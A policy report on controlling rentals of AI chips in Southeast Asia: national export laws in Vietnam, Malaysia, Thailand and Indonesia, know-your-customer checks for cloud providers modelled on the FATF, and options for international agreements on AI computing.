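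Providers might then put their next servers in Vietnam. However, northern Vietnam had rolling blackouts in 2023, and faults on undersea cables have repeatedly slowed the country's internet. Both problems raise the cost of a training run, but neither would stop one in a data centre with its own power supply.

Removal would not reopen the lawful rental market to Chinese companies, as the third row shows. The larger risk is diversion to China, with which Vietnam shares a land border of about 1,300 kilometres. A smuggler would no longer have to get past a licence application that names the final user. BIS considered this risk serious enough in Malaysia and Thailand to require licences for ordinary local buyers.

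The Commerce Department could deal with the risk by removing Vietnam from D:1 and adding it to the list of five on the same day. Vietnam would then have the same status as Singapore for AI chips. American cloud companies there would gain an exemption, local ones would still need licences, and Vietnam would get easier access to other restricted goods.

Those other goods may matter more to Vietnam than AI chips do. The US-ASEAN Business Council mentions C-130 transport aircraft, F-16 fighters, jet engines and civilian nuclear power equipment. An offer without AI chips could therefore still appeal to Vietnam, and the United States would concede less by making it.

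### What Decree 259 covers

Vietnam issued its own strategic trade law, Decree 259/2025, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect the same day. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam* describes a system that covers exports, goods imported temporarily for reexport, transhipment, transit and cross-border transfers. A company needs a licence for any of these if the goods are in a catalogue of dual-use items.

One of the catalogue's ten main categories, electronics, includes high-performance integrated circuits, which appear to include AI chips. The computer category covers only systems for extreme environments and equipment for simulating missile designs. Individual ministries publish the details, and goods need a licence only if they match both a customs code and a technical specification in the catalogue. Customs authorities normally classify a loose chip and a finished server under different codes. If the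 catalogue lists only the chip's code, a company might be able to send the same chip to China inside a server without a Vietnamese licence.

In Vietnam, an exporter applies to the ministry responsible for the goods, which for computers is the Ministry of Science and Technology. The application includes a letter, in English and Vietnamese, in which the end user commits not to use the goods for weapons of mass destruction or supply them to designated entities. The ministry normally has seven working days to decide, or longer if it has to consult other ministries. A licence for one shipment lasts three months. A company that has run a certified compliance programme for at least two years can instead get a 12-month licence for unlimited quantities.

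These conditions suit a weapons control better than a control on AI computing. A Chinese internet company could truthfully promise that it was not building a nuclear weapon, and could meet the other half of the commitment by not supplying the chips to anyone Vietnam had designated. Seven days is also very little time to trace the owners of a trading company in Hong Kong.

The decree doesn't appear to cover cloud services. It regulates goods that cross a border, and a customer in Shenzhen who rents a chip in Hanoi moves no goods. Importing the chip into Vietnam wouldn't need a licence either, unless the importer planned to send it on to another country. Vietnam therefore has roughly the same gap as most American allies. However, its Telecommunications Law of 2023 brought data centres and cloud computing under government supervision. Vietnam could use that law to require customer checks without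 rewriting its export controls.

Some of the decree's duties would still help American investigators looking for servers that had passed through Vietnam, because they would know which records to request. Companies must keep records for five years, report annually and cooperate with inspections. If an exporter discovers that goods may be going to a weapons programme or a designated entity, it must tell the trade and defence ministries.

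### The trade framework with Washington

The United States and Vietnam announced a framework for a trade agreement sixteen days after the decree. The timing suggests that the Vietnamese government wanted to show it could protect sensitive goods, though it also has international obligations to control material for weapons of mass destruction.

Tran, Nguyen and Tran, lawyers at Baker McKenzie, summarise the framework's main commitments. Vietnamese goods would generally face a 20% tariff, though some products would face none. Vietnam would open its market to American industrial and farm goods and remove technical barriers to cars, medical devices and medicines. The lawyers' summary contains no terms on export controls. The two governments' announcements in October 2025 seem to go no further than a general willingness to cooperate on them, and would not oblige Vietnam to restrict rentals of AI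 chips.

The negotiators hoped to conclude the full agreement by the end of 2025. The Supreme Court's decision on tariffs has since changed what each side can offer. If Washington wants Vietnam to check cloud customers, its best leverage is probably the removal from D:1 that Trump has already promised, provided it makes the removal conditional on those checks before BIS publishes the rule.

### Malaysia's permit and its trade agreement

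Malaysia began to control AI chips by name before Washington put the country on the list. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that companies needed a permit to export, tranship or send in transit high-performance US-origin AI chips. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for goods not on Malaysia's own control list, and required at least 30 days' notice.

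The permit requirement is stricter than Singapore's rules in one way, because it covers servers that only pass through a Malaysian airport. But it applies only to chips leaving the country. A provider in Johor that rents 2,000 B200s to a company in Shanghai needs no permit, because the chips stay in Malaysia. The Strategic Trade Act also covers technology sent abroad electronically, but computing power is unlikely to count as technology, for the same reasons as in Singapore.

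The trade agreement that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed with Trump on 26 October 2025 went much further. Under its export control clause, Malaysia should align itself with unilateral American controls and ensure that its companies do not undermine them. Taken literally, this would require Malaysia to stop data centres from renting large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese companies without an American licence. A month later, China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had serious concerns about parts of the agreement.

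Washington's ability to rely on the export control clause is now doubtful. Malaysia accepted the agreement partly to secure a 19% tariff, and the Supreme Court's ruling removed the legal basis for such tariffs. On 26 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that tariff talks would continue into the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). Malaysia wants to keep the total rate on its goods at no more than 19%. Until those talks end, the clause looks more like a subject of negotiation than a settled duty.

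### Anwar's distinction between investors

Malaysia's first response to the November rule was cooperative. Johari said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia's data centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had officially communicated them, and was investigating allegations that companies had re-exported chips.

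Johari was speaking in Shenzhen, where many of the affected customers have their offices. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) says he wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties. The second question matters because landlords who rent space to other companies own much of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. A landlord who has never bought an AI chip could still be in trouble if a tenant's servers do work for a company in Beijing.

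Anwar took a firmer line on 1 December. He accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had concerns about Trump's decision but also had to consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry.

This distinction is hard to apply to the rule. BIS exempts American companies from the new destination licence but requires Malaysian, Chinese and other foreign companies to apply for it. The control on rentals applies to everyone. Malaysia cannot make Nvidia ship chips to a Chinese investor, so Anwar's position would matter mainly for chips already in the country. For example, if a local provider ignored the February deadline and kept its Chinese tenant, the Malaysian government could decline to help BIS find out.

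That would be risky, given BIS's warning about countries that tolerate evasion. On 6 December Anwar called the situation quite worrying but under control for now, and two ministers, including Johari, were to assess the impact (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)). Anwar's remarks may therefore be an opening position, but they show that a Malaysian promise to copy the American headquarters test would be hard to defend at home.

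Johor would bear much of the cost, because it has most of the new capacity and depends partly on Chinese demand. Its state government also has some influence over who builds there. A state committee has vetted data centre projects since 2024, mainly for their water and electricity use, and has turned many down. Johor could also ask applicants who their tenants will be, but tracing a tenant's ultimate parent takes different expertise from estimating water use, and the check would come too late for data centres that already have approval.

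### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand's export control law, the 2019 Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act, concentrates on those weapons, so it would be a poor basis for restricting a chatbot developer's use of rented chips. The Board of Investment, which gives tax breaks to foreign investors, may have more practical influence. In January 2025 it approved a data hosting project by TikTok worth about $3.8 billion. The board could make customer checks a condition of future tax breaks, but a company could forgo the tax breaks if it valued its Chinese customers more.

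Thailand has as much reason as Malaysia to be careful, because Chinese owners and tenants are about as important to its data centres. The White House science adviser also accused Moonshot of training a model in Thailand.

Indonesia has the least developed export control law of the four. It has relied on separate rules for trade, customs, nuclear material and chemicals instead of a single strategic trade law. This would make it hard for Indonesia to match even the older American controls on shipping chips, let alone those on renting them. Neither Indonesia nor the United States required export control approval for the Blackwell deal between Indosat and INF Tech.

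In their 2025 trade frameworks with the United States, both countries made general promises to cooperate on export controls in return for tariffs of 19%. These promises are vaguer than Malaysia's and have been weakened by the same court ruling. Indonesia also became a full member of BRICS, the group that includes China and Russia, in January 2025, while Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam became partner countries that year. BRICS membership does not commit a government to anything on export controls, but these ties show that all four countries want good relations with China as well as the United States.

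Thailand and Indonesia have a lot at stake in the November rule, but it is less clear how they will respond. Indonesia's immediate problem is supply. Its government wants to more than triple the country's data centre capacity, and was seeking investment from Nvidia as recently as July.

### The halt in server shipments

The rule's first big effect came from Nvidia. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that the company had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters account of that report carried by the Straits Times, says partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Three people familiar with the matter did not know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia,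 Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment.

The rule does not require a halt this broad, since it lets shipments continue with a licence and exempts American-headquartered buyers. Nvidia may have needed time to work out which orders qualified. It also had reason to be cautious, because a mistaken shipment to the region would have been very embarrassing.

The reason for the halt makes little difference to a local cloud company, which may have borrowed money to buy servers and promised customers access by a certain date. A halt of a few weeks would be an inconvenience, but if it lasts for months, American cloud companies, which can probably sort out their exemption first, could take over customers who never had anything to do with China.

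Investors have also begun to react. Garcia Herrero reports that the American private equity firms that own some of the region's largest operators are all considering selling. Potential buyers now have to ask how much of a data centre's rent comes from Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero found $3.6 billion of loans to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from China-linked customers, and thinks the true figure is higher because data are scarce. The $18.9 billion that Chinese banks pledged to ByteDance was 64% of a loan reportedly meant for data centres in South-East Asia.

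It is too early to tell whether Chinese customers are leaving. The first signs should come from Malaysia's server imports, chip rental prices and BIS's decisions on licences for Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero points out that a trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January 2027, before the deadline for existing rentals. Washington could soften the rule as part of a new deal, so a provider that cancels a Chinese contract in December might lose business that the softened rule would have allowed.

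### Why ASEAN has not acted together

Four of the five countries on the American list, all except Brazil, belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN does not appear to have taken a common position on the rule, and Singapore and Malaysia have each approached the US government separately. ASEAN decides by consensus and has no common export control law, so it could not impose a joint control on rentals even if its members wanted one.

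American law also treats the members differently. Four are on the new five-country list. Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia are in D:1. Myanmar is in D:5, so the rule treats a company headquartered there like one from China. The Philippines, Brunei and Timor-Leste are in none of these groups, and a local company there can generally buy AI chips without a licence if it won't serve large Chinese customers. A campaign to remove the five-country list would not help Vietnam, and might lose the Philippines an advantage it has only just gained.

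Southeast Asian governments might find it easier to agree on a shared list of customer checks than on a joint protest, because the list would stop providers from moving between Johor and Batam to avoid stricter checks. But Singapore has little reason to wait for ten other governments when it may be able to secure an exemption for its own companies first.

### The four countries compared

Malaysia matters most to Chinese companies today because of the data center capacity in Johor. It has also made the most specific promises to Washington, although it may no longer feel bound by them. Vietnam has fewer chips to rent out but could gain a clearer reward for cooperating. Thailand, like Malaysia, depends on Chinese tenants, but it has no chip permit comparable to Malaysia's. Indonesia would have to build most of its legal system for export controls from scratch.

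| | Vietnam | Malaysia | Thailand | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why its local buyers need an American licence | Country Group D:1 | List of five countries | List of five countries | List of five countries |
| Exemption for American-headquartered buyers | Apparently none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its own control on chips leaving | Licence for goods in the Decree 259 catalogue | Permit for American AI chips, including in transit | Law focused on weapons of mass destruction | Separate rules, with no single strategic trade law |
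| Its own control on rentals | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Export control terms with Washington | General cooperation at most | Alignment with American controls, of doubtful force | General cooperation | General cooperation |
| What it wants | Removal from D:1 and D:3 | Tariffs of at most 19%, and no limits on non-American investors | Continued data centre investment | More chips and data centres |

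## How would countries run a common check on cloud customers?

Under a common check, cloud providers in every participating country would identify their large customers, trace each one to its ultimate parent company and record how much computing it uses. They would report this to a government, which would share it with its partners. No group of countries appears to do this yet. Providers already hold much of the data, because they bill customers by use. Combining the data across companies and borders would be harder, as would verifying it with the few inspectors available.

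The closest model is the system of bank customer checks that governments coordinate through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). It has changed laws in most of the world but has done much less to reveal who really owns companies.

### From a proposal to a draft rule

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States make cloud providers check any customer renting enough computing power to train a leading AI model. The provider would verify the customer's identity and owners, keep records and tell the government about high-risk customers. The threshold would be roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so providers would have to check only a handful of customers.

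Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would push Chinese companies towards other suppliers, and that a provider can cut off a rental at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported chip. They wanted to start by restricting only companies on the Entity List. The remote access rule goes much further, because it covers every company headquartered in China and starts at a few hundred chips.

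The Commerce Department proposed part of this idea in a draft rule of 29 January 2024. The rule would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to run a written, risk-based "customer identification program", according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Mondaq (2024) adds that the draft covered their foreign resellers and gave companies a year to comply. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

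In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected final rules by the end of 2024, but none followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the draft as not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the draft; he had signed the other during his first term.

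The draft would not have covered a Malaysian provider that bought its own chips and had no American partner. It would have been more useful inside the United States, where the remote access rule seems to leave a gap. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

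### What BIS has asked for since

In May 2025 BIS warned that Americans might need a licence to help train an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the requirement applied if they knew the work would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and that a cloud provider would rarely know that.

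The guidance of May 2026 confirmed that chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, closing what the Washington think tank FDD (2026) calls a loophole. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore advised exporters to investigate buyers rigorously. But the guidance covered who receives chips, so it gave data centres little help in checking who rents them.

Two other programmes at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are closer to a working customer check. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) set out procedures for chip factories and packaging companies. Factories must report quarterly to BIS on certain chip designers that place orders. Miller & Chevalier confirm that this rule stayed in force when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

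The other is a programme for approved data centres, formally called Data Center Validated End User, which BIS created in 2024. American officials vet a foreign data centre in advance, and exporters can then send it chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. This would be a natural starting point for the "trusted access" that Singapore wants. However, inventory logs only show whether the chips are still there, so a common check would also need records of who the customers are and how they use the chips.

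### Identifying the customer and its parent

Egan and Heim based their list of questions on those that banks ask. A provider would collect the company's name, registration number, directors and proof of incorporation, and its owners' names, nationalities and dates of birth. The provider would check the answers against government registers and ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to rent it to anyone else.

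However, a bank's ownership check differs from the test in the remote access rule. A bank identifies a company's "beneficial owners", meaning the people who control it, and American rules have used a threshold of 25% of the shares. The remote access rule depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If thousands of investors own a Shenzhen company, a bank might find no shareholder above 25%, although the company's Singapore subsidiary clearly has a Chinese parent. A Chinese citizen who owns an independent Singapore start-up would appear in a bank's check, but the start-up would not count as Chinese under the remote access rule. A common form would have to cover both the beneficial owners and the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters.

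Countries would also need a shared way to tell when customers in different countries are the same company. Financial regulators already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Its database can record a company's ultimate parent, although companies may decline to report one for certain reasons. Cloud providers could require this code from large customers instead of inventing their own codes.

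The check would also have to cover the right services. A company can rent bare machines and install its own software, or upload its data to a platform that manages model training for it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that the Senate's version of the bill covers only the rental of bare machines, and recommends adding managed platforms. The House version seems broad enough to cover finished software too. Using that definition for customer checks could extend them to people who only want to use a chatbot, which would produce a huge number of checks and very little useful information.

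Chinese cloud companies are already familiar with identity checks. *Split Skies* (2026) describes an attempt to rent servers in mainland China for a study of internet traffic, which required verification procedures that the researchers "could not easily satisfy from abroad". Chinese customers are therefore more likely to object to a foreign government seeing the results than to the check itself.

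### Adding up use

Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, note that providers can already monitor each customer's computing through ordinary billing. But countries would have to choose between adding up TPP, which measures speed, and adding up the operations that the chips actually perform. Avellar and Grunewald calculate total operations as follows:

Total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

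A customer who rents 250 B200s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the provider cannot measure that percentage, it can assume a standard figure or estimate it from the chips' power consumption.

A limit on TPP is easier to apply before a contract starts, because the provider knows how many chips it will provide. A limit on total operations also covers a small cluster that runs for a long time, but the provider has to keep counting operations. A common check could record both TPP and total operations.

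### One customer in two countries

A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen could rent 250 B200s from a provider in Johor and another 250 from an unrelated provider in Batam. Each rental would have an aggregate TPP of 9 million, below the American threshold of 12 million, but the two together would total 18 million.

| Who is looking | What they see without shared data | What they could see with shared data |
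|---|---|---|
| Each provider | A Singapore company renting 250 chips, and its Chinese parent if the provider traces ownership | The parent, and the customer's total of 18 million |
| The Malaysian and Indonesian governments | Nothing, unless they ask the local provider | Both rentals and the parent |
| The Singapore government | The company's registration and ownership records, but neither rental | Both rentals |
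| The US government | Past licence applications for the chips, but no current list of customers | Both rentals and the parent |

A government office could combine the reports and tell each provider only that its customer had passed the limit, so the providers would not need to learn each other's names.

Sharing data would not by itself make these rentals subject to a licence, because the two data centres are not linked. Participating countries would have to agree to count a customer's rentals from different providers together. Counting them together would matter mainly for inference, which does not need linked clusters.

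The reporting threshold would also have to be well below the licence threshold. If providers reported only rentals above 12 million, neither rental would appear in the shared data and nobody could add them up. A threshold of 3 million, or 84 B200s, would reveal both, but would also cover many more customers that have nothing to do with China.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report each customer's use to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. A 90-day rental could end before the report arrived. This schedule might catch repeat offenders, but preventing a forbidden rental would require a check when the customer signs the contract or adds chips.

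### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF issues 40 recommendations, including standards for customer checks, which countries adopt through their own laws. Officials from other countries review how well each government has carried them out, and the FATF publishes their report. It also lists countries that fall short, and asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to the worst.

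The system has been good at changing laws. The FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, compared with 36% in 2012. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF put a country on its public "grey list" for increased monitoring.

It has been much less effective at identifying owners, which a cloud check would depend on. The 2022 review found that about half of countries had adequate laws for this, but only 9% applied them effectively. In an experiment for *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification.

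American policy has also moved backwards. Egan and Heim hoped that a new register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to detect. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Both figures are rough, and Pol's excludes crimes the checks may have deterred.

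Checking cloud customers should cost much less than checking bank customers, because banks have billions of accounts while few companies rent hundreds of AI chips. Several days of a lawyer's time would add little to the cost of such a rental. But providers might not take the check seriously without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce bank reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

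### Where the comparison with banks fails

Governments broadly agree that money laundering is wrong, and China has belonged to the FATF since 2007. But China would not join a system for restricting its own companies, and its trading partners would have to decide whether to take part over its objections. The FATF can also present its standards as neutral, while a check for Chinese parent companies is plainly aimed at one country, even if every customer fills in the same form.

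A bank's staff can also look for signs of a crime, such as payments that make no sense for the customer's business, but a Chinese company that rents chips to train a chatbot may look like any other cloud customer. Only its ownership and the size of its rental matter, so if the provider gets the ownership wrong, watching the customer's behaviour is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

The pressure to comply also differs. Banks need other banks to move money every day, so a country on a FATF list feels the effects quickly, but a data centre that loses its supply of new chips can keep running the ones it has.

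The FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, 11 years after its creation. If a cloud equivalent took as long, AI chips would go through several generations before it listed a country. Egan and Heim still recommend a similar body for AI computing, which would share information about risks and align standards.

### Privacy, secrecy and data that cannot leave

A provider can run the basic check without reading a customer's code or data. The number of chips, how they are connected and how long they run can suggest whether a customer is training a model or running one. But this evidence is not conclusive, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing what a customer is doing. The check is therefore better at identifying customers than at establishing what they use the chips for.

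Information about owners is more sensitive because it can include home addresses and identity documents, which data-protection laws cover in many countries. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access to registers of company owners because it interfered too much with privacy. Banks can still consult the registers because the law requires them to check their customers. European cloud providers would probably need a similar legal duty to get the same access.

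Bank secrecy laws also needed exceptions for reporting. Singapore's Banking Act, for example, forbids banks from disclosing customer information except in listed circumstances. Cloud providers often promise confidentiality in their contracts, and one that voluntarily reported a customer could be sued for breaking that promise. A law requiring the report would give the provider a defence. It would also need to protect providers that share information with one another, since competition law can restrict exchanges between rivals. Egan and Heim note that American authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats, which is a partial precedent.

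Data-localisation laws, which limit what data may leave a country, create a different conflict. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A parent company in Shenzhen might therefore say that it cannot hand over ownership records for an American investigation. The cloud provider could refuse to rent to the customer, but an honest company might then lose its supplier because two governments had made incompatible demands.

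Host countries could limit what they disclose by keeping full records at home and sharing only each company's identifier, parent and total use. Cryptographic techniques can also let two organisations find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest, but the matching would work only if both lists used the same identifier. A government would still have to obtain the underlying records through legal channels before punishing anyone.

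### Who would inspect the providers?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, and the administration was asking for money to raise that number to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). A year earlier, BIS had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30 (Axios 2025, *BIS head defends budget hike request*). The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs.

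The undated list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* has 11 posts, none of them in Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Singapore post also handles Malaysia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects, so even 65 officials worldwide could make frequent visits to only a small share of the sites.

BIS may get more money in 2027. The House's spending bill would give it the $450 million that the administration requested, $215 million more than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Senate committees had not begun work on their versions by 30 June, according to American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funding roughly doubled between 2013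 and 2024.

The officers' existing work also differs from auditing a cloud provider. They visit a buyer before BIS decides on a licence, or check after shipment that the goods have arrived and that the buyer is using them properly. A visit can confirm that servers are in the right building, although even that is not certain. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro over an alleged smuggling scheme that included deceiving inspectors about which servers were on site.

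Auditing customer records would require less travel than inspecting sites. An auditor could compare the computing that a provider reports for each customer with the provider's bills, its power use and the number of chips in the building. A large gap would justify a visit. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective and on-site inspections as highly effective, but they base these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

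They also suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not do now. This would let the system grow without a large increase in government staff. But if providers chose and paid their own auditors, an auditor might hesitate to report a valuable client, so governments would need to repeat some audits themselves.

Host-country officials who are trained and authorized to examine usage logs would be better suited to routine checks than American officials, because they speak the local language and can use local company registers. American officials could then focus on suspicious cases and review a sample of their partners' work, much as FATF members review one another.

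## What form could an agreement on AI computing take?

Governments could coordinate controls on rented AI chips in at least seven ways, from new entries on the Wassenaar lists to a broad AI agreement that includes China. For AI chips, the United States has tried sorting countries into tiers of access and making deals with one government at a time. Both are quick because Washington controls the supply of chips and can largely set the terms. A shared standard for checking customers would deal with rentals more directly, but governments would have to write it first.

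| Form | Proponents or closest example | Members | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entries on the Wassenaar lists | Some critics of a new regime | 42 countries, including Russia | All members, by consensus |
| A fifth export control regime | Wolf and Emily Weinstein | Allies that supply advanced technology | Not settled |
| A pact among chip and equipment makers | The 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands | A handful of producers | Each government, after informal talks |
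| Tiers of access | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule | None, since the United States sorts the countries | Washington |
| Bilateral agreements | The Trump administration's deals in the Gulf | The United States and one host country at a time | The two governments |
| Mutual recognition of customer checks | Egan and Heim's proposed standards body for computing | Countries with large cloud industries | Members set the standard and judge one another |
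| A wider AI agreement | China, which opposes small groups | All the main AI powers, including China | Probably consensus |

### New entries on the Wassenaar lists

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could add AI chips to their common control list by agreeing on a threshold for total processing performance (TPP). Each member would then require export licences for those chips under its own law. But Russia could block the entry, and none of the five countries on the new American list is a member. The entry would cover only chips that leave a country, not chips that stay there, even if foreign customers use them remotely.

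Even after countries agree to control an item, the control can take years to become law. After the Arab Spring, human rights groups worried that governments were using new digital tools to spy on their citizens (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). Wassenaar's members added software for breaking into computers and phones to their control list in December 2013. Security researchers objected that the first US draft would restrict their work, and BIS did not issue its rule until October 2021.

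### Wolf's fifth regime

Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, wants a new export control regime alongside the existing four. He and Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed it in the 2022 article "COCOM's Daughter", and Wolf presented the idea to the Senate Banking Committee in February 2023.

A core group of allies would start the regime without Russia. They would adopt controls that Russia or its allies block in existing regimes. They would also control technology for reasons the older regimes do not cover, such as economic security and human rights. Wolf did not specify how members would make decisions. If they copied CoCom's unanimity rule, one reluctant government could stall a new control.

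Wolf also drew up ten standards for national export control agencies, which may matter more for rented chips than the regime. A government that met them could restrict exports of unlisted goods and exports to particular countries and named companies. It could also restrict what its own citizens and companies do to support a forbidden end use, even one unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. With that power, Japan or Germany could probably stop a cloud company from renting chips to a barred customer, which their current export laws rarely allow. Agencies would also share enforcement information and declassified intelligence, and cut paperwork for trade among countries that met the standards.

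Wolf lists nine objections to the regime, including that export control officials are already overstretched, that no country has a clear idea of which technologies to cover, and that China could retaliate against members or accuse them of hoarding technology. Countries also have little incentive to join, since members would have to accept more controls and lose sales. Wolf considers the concerns valid but not insurmountable. The lack of incentive seems the hardest to overcome for host countries, which earn money from rentals and would gain little from a group of technology suppliers.

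The regime would add little control over today's leading AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule already covers them. But Wolf expects that rule to be effective only briefly for most products, since it gives foreign companies a reason to replace the American technology they use. The regime would therefore be a safeguard in case a foreign company builds a powerful chip without American technology.

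### A pact among chip and equipment makers

A few governments could also agree to control exports of particular products without creating an institution. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands did this for chip-making equipment in 2023, and the STRIDE Act would have the State Department seek more such coordination. An agreement on AI chips would need the United States, whose companies design most of them, and Taiwan, whose factories make them.

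If Taiwan put conditions on rentals in its export licences for servers, a buyer who broke them would risk losing Taiwanese supplies as well as American ones.

The 2023 understanding was narrow. Wolf noted at the time that it would not restrict services by Dutch and Japanese citizens or impose end-user controls like the American Entity List. A pact on AI chips could also omit rentals. It would place no duties on host governments and would not affect servers already in their data centres. A stricter pact on chip-making equipment might increase demand for rentals, because Chinese factories would make fewer chips.

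### Tiers of access: the AI Diffusion Rule

Washington can avoid negotiating a common rule by sorting countries into groups and giving each a different level of access. The Biden administration tried this in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world but made exceptions, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025).

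CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* divides the countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No limit within these countries for companies headquartered there |
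| 2 | Most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, about 120 countries had import caps. Each could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s (about 790 million TPP) through 2027. A country that used up its allowance in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more.

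There were three main ways around the cap. A company could buy the equivalent of up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence if the seller or buyer notified BIS. A Tier 2 company that met strict security standards could apply for approval to build up the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The rule also offered to double a country's cap if its government signed an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones.

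The national caps would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security set them in total processing performance. The Center for Strategic and International Studies calculates that a cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, which are newer and more powerful.

Even so, the caps were generous by one measure. The rule aimed to keep Tier 2 countries behind the frontier of AI, which it placed at models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If a country put its whole allowance into one cluster and ran it at 40% of that peak, the time needed to reach the frontier would be:

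10²⁶ ÷ (49,901 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 days

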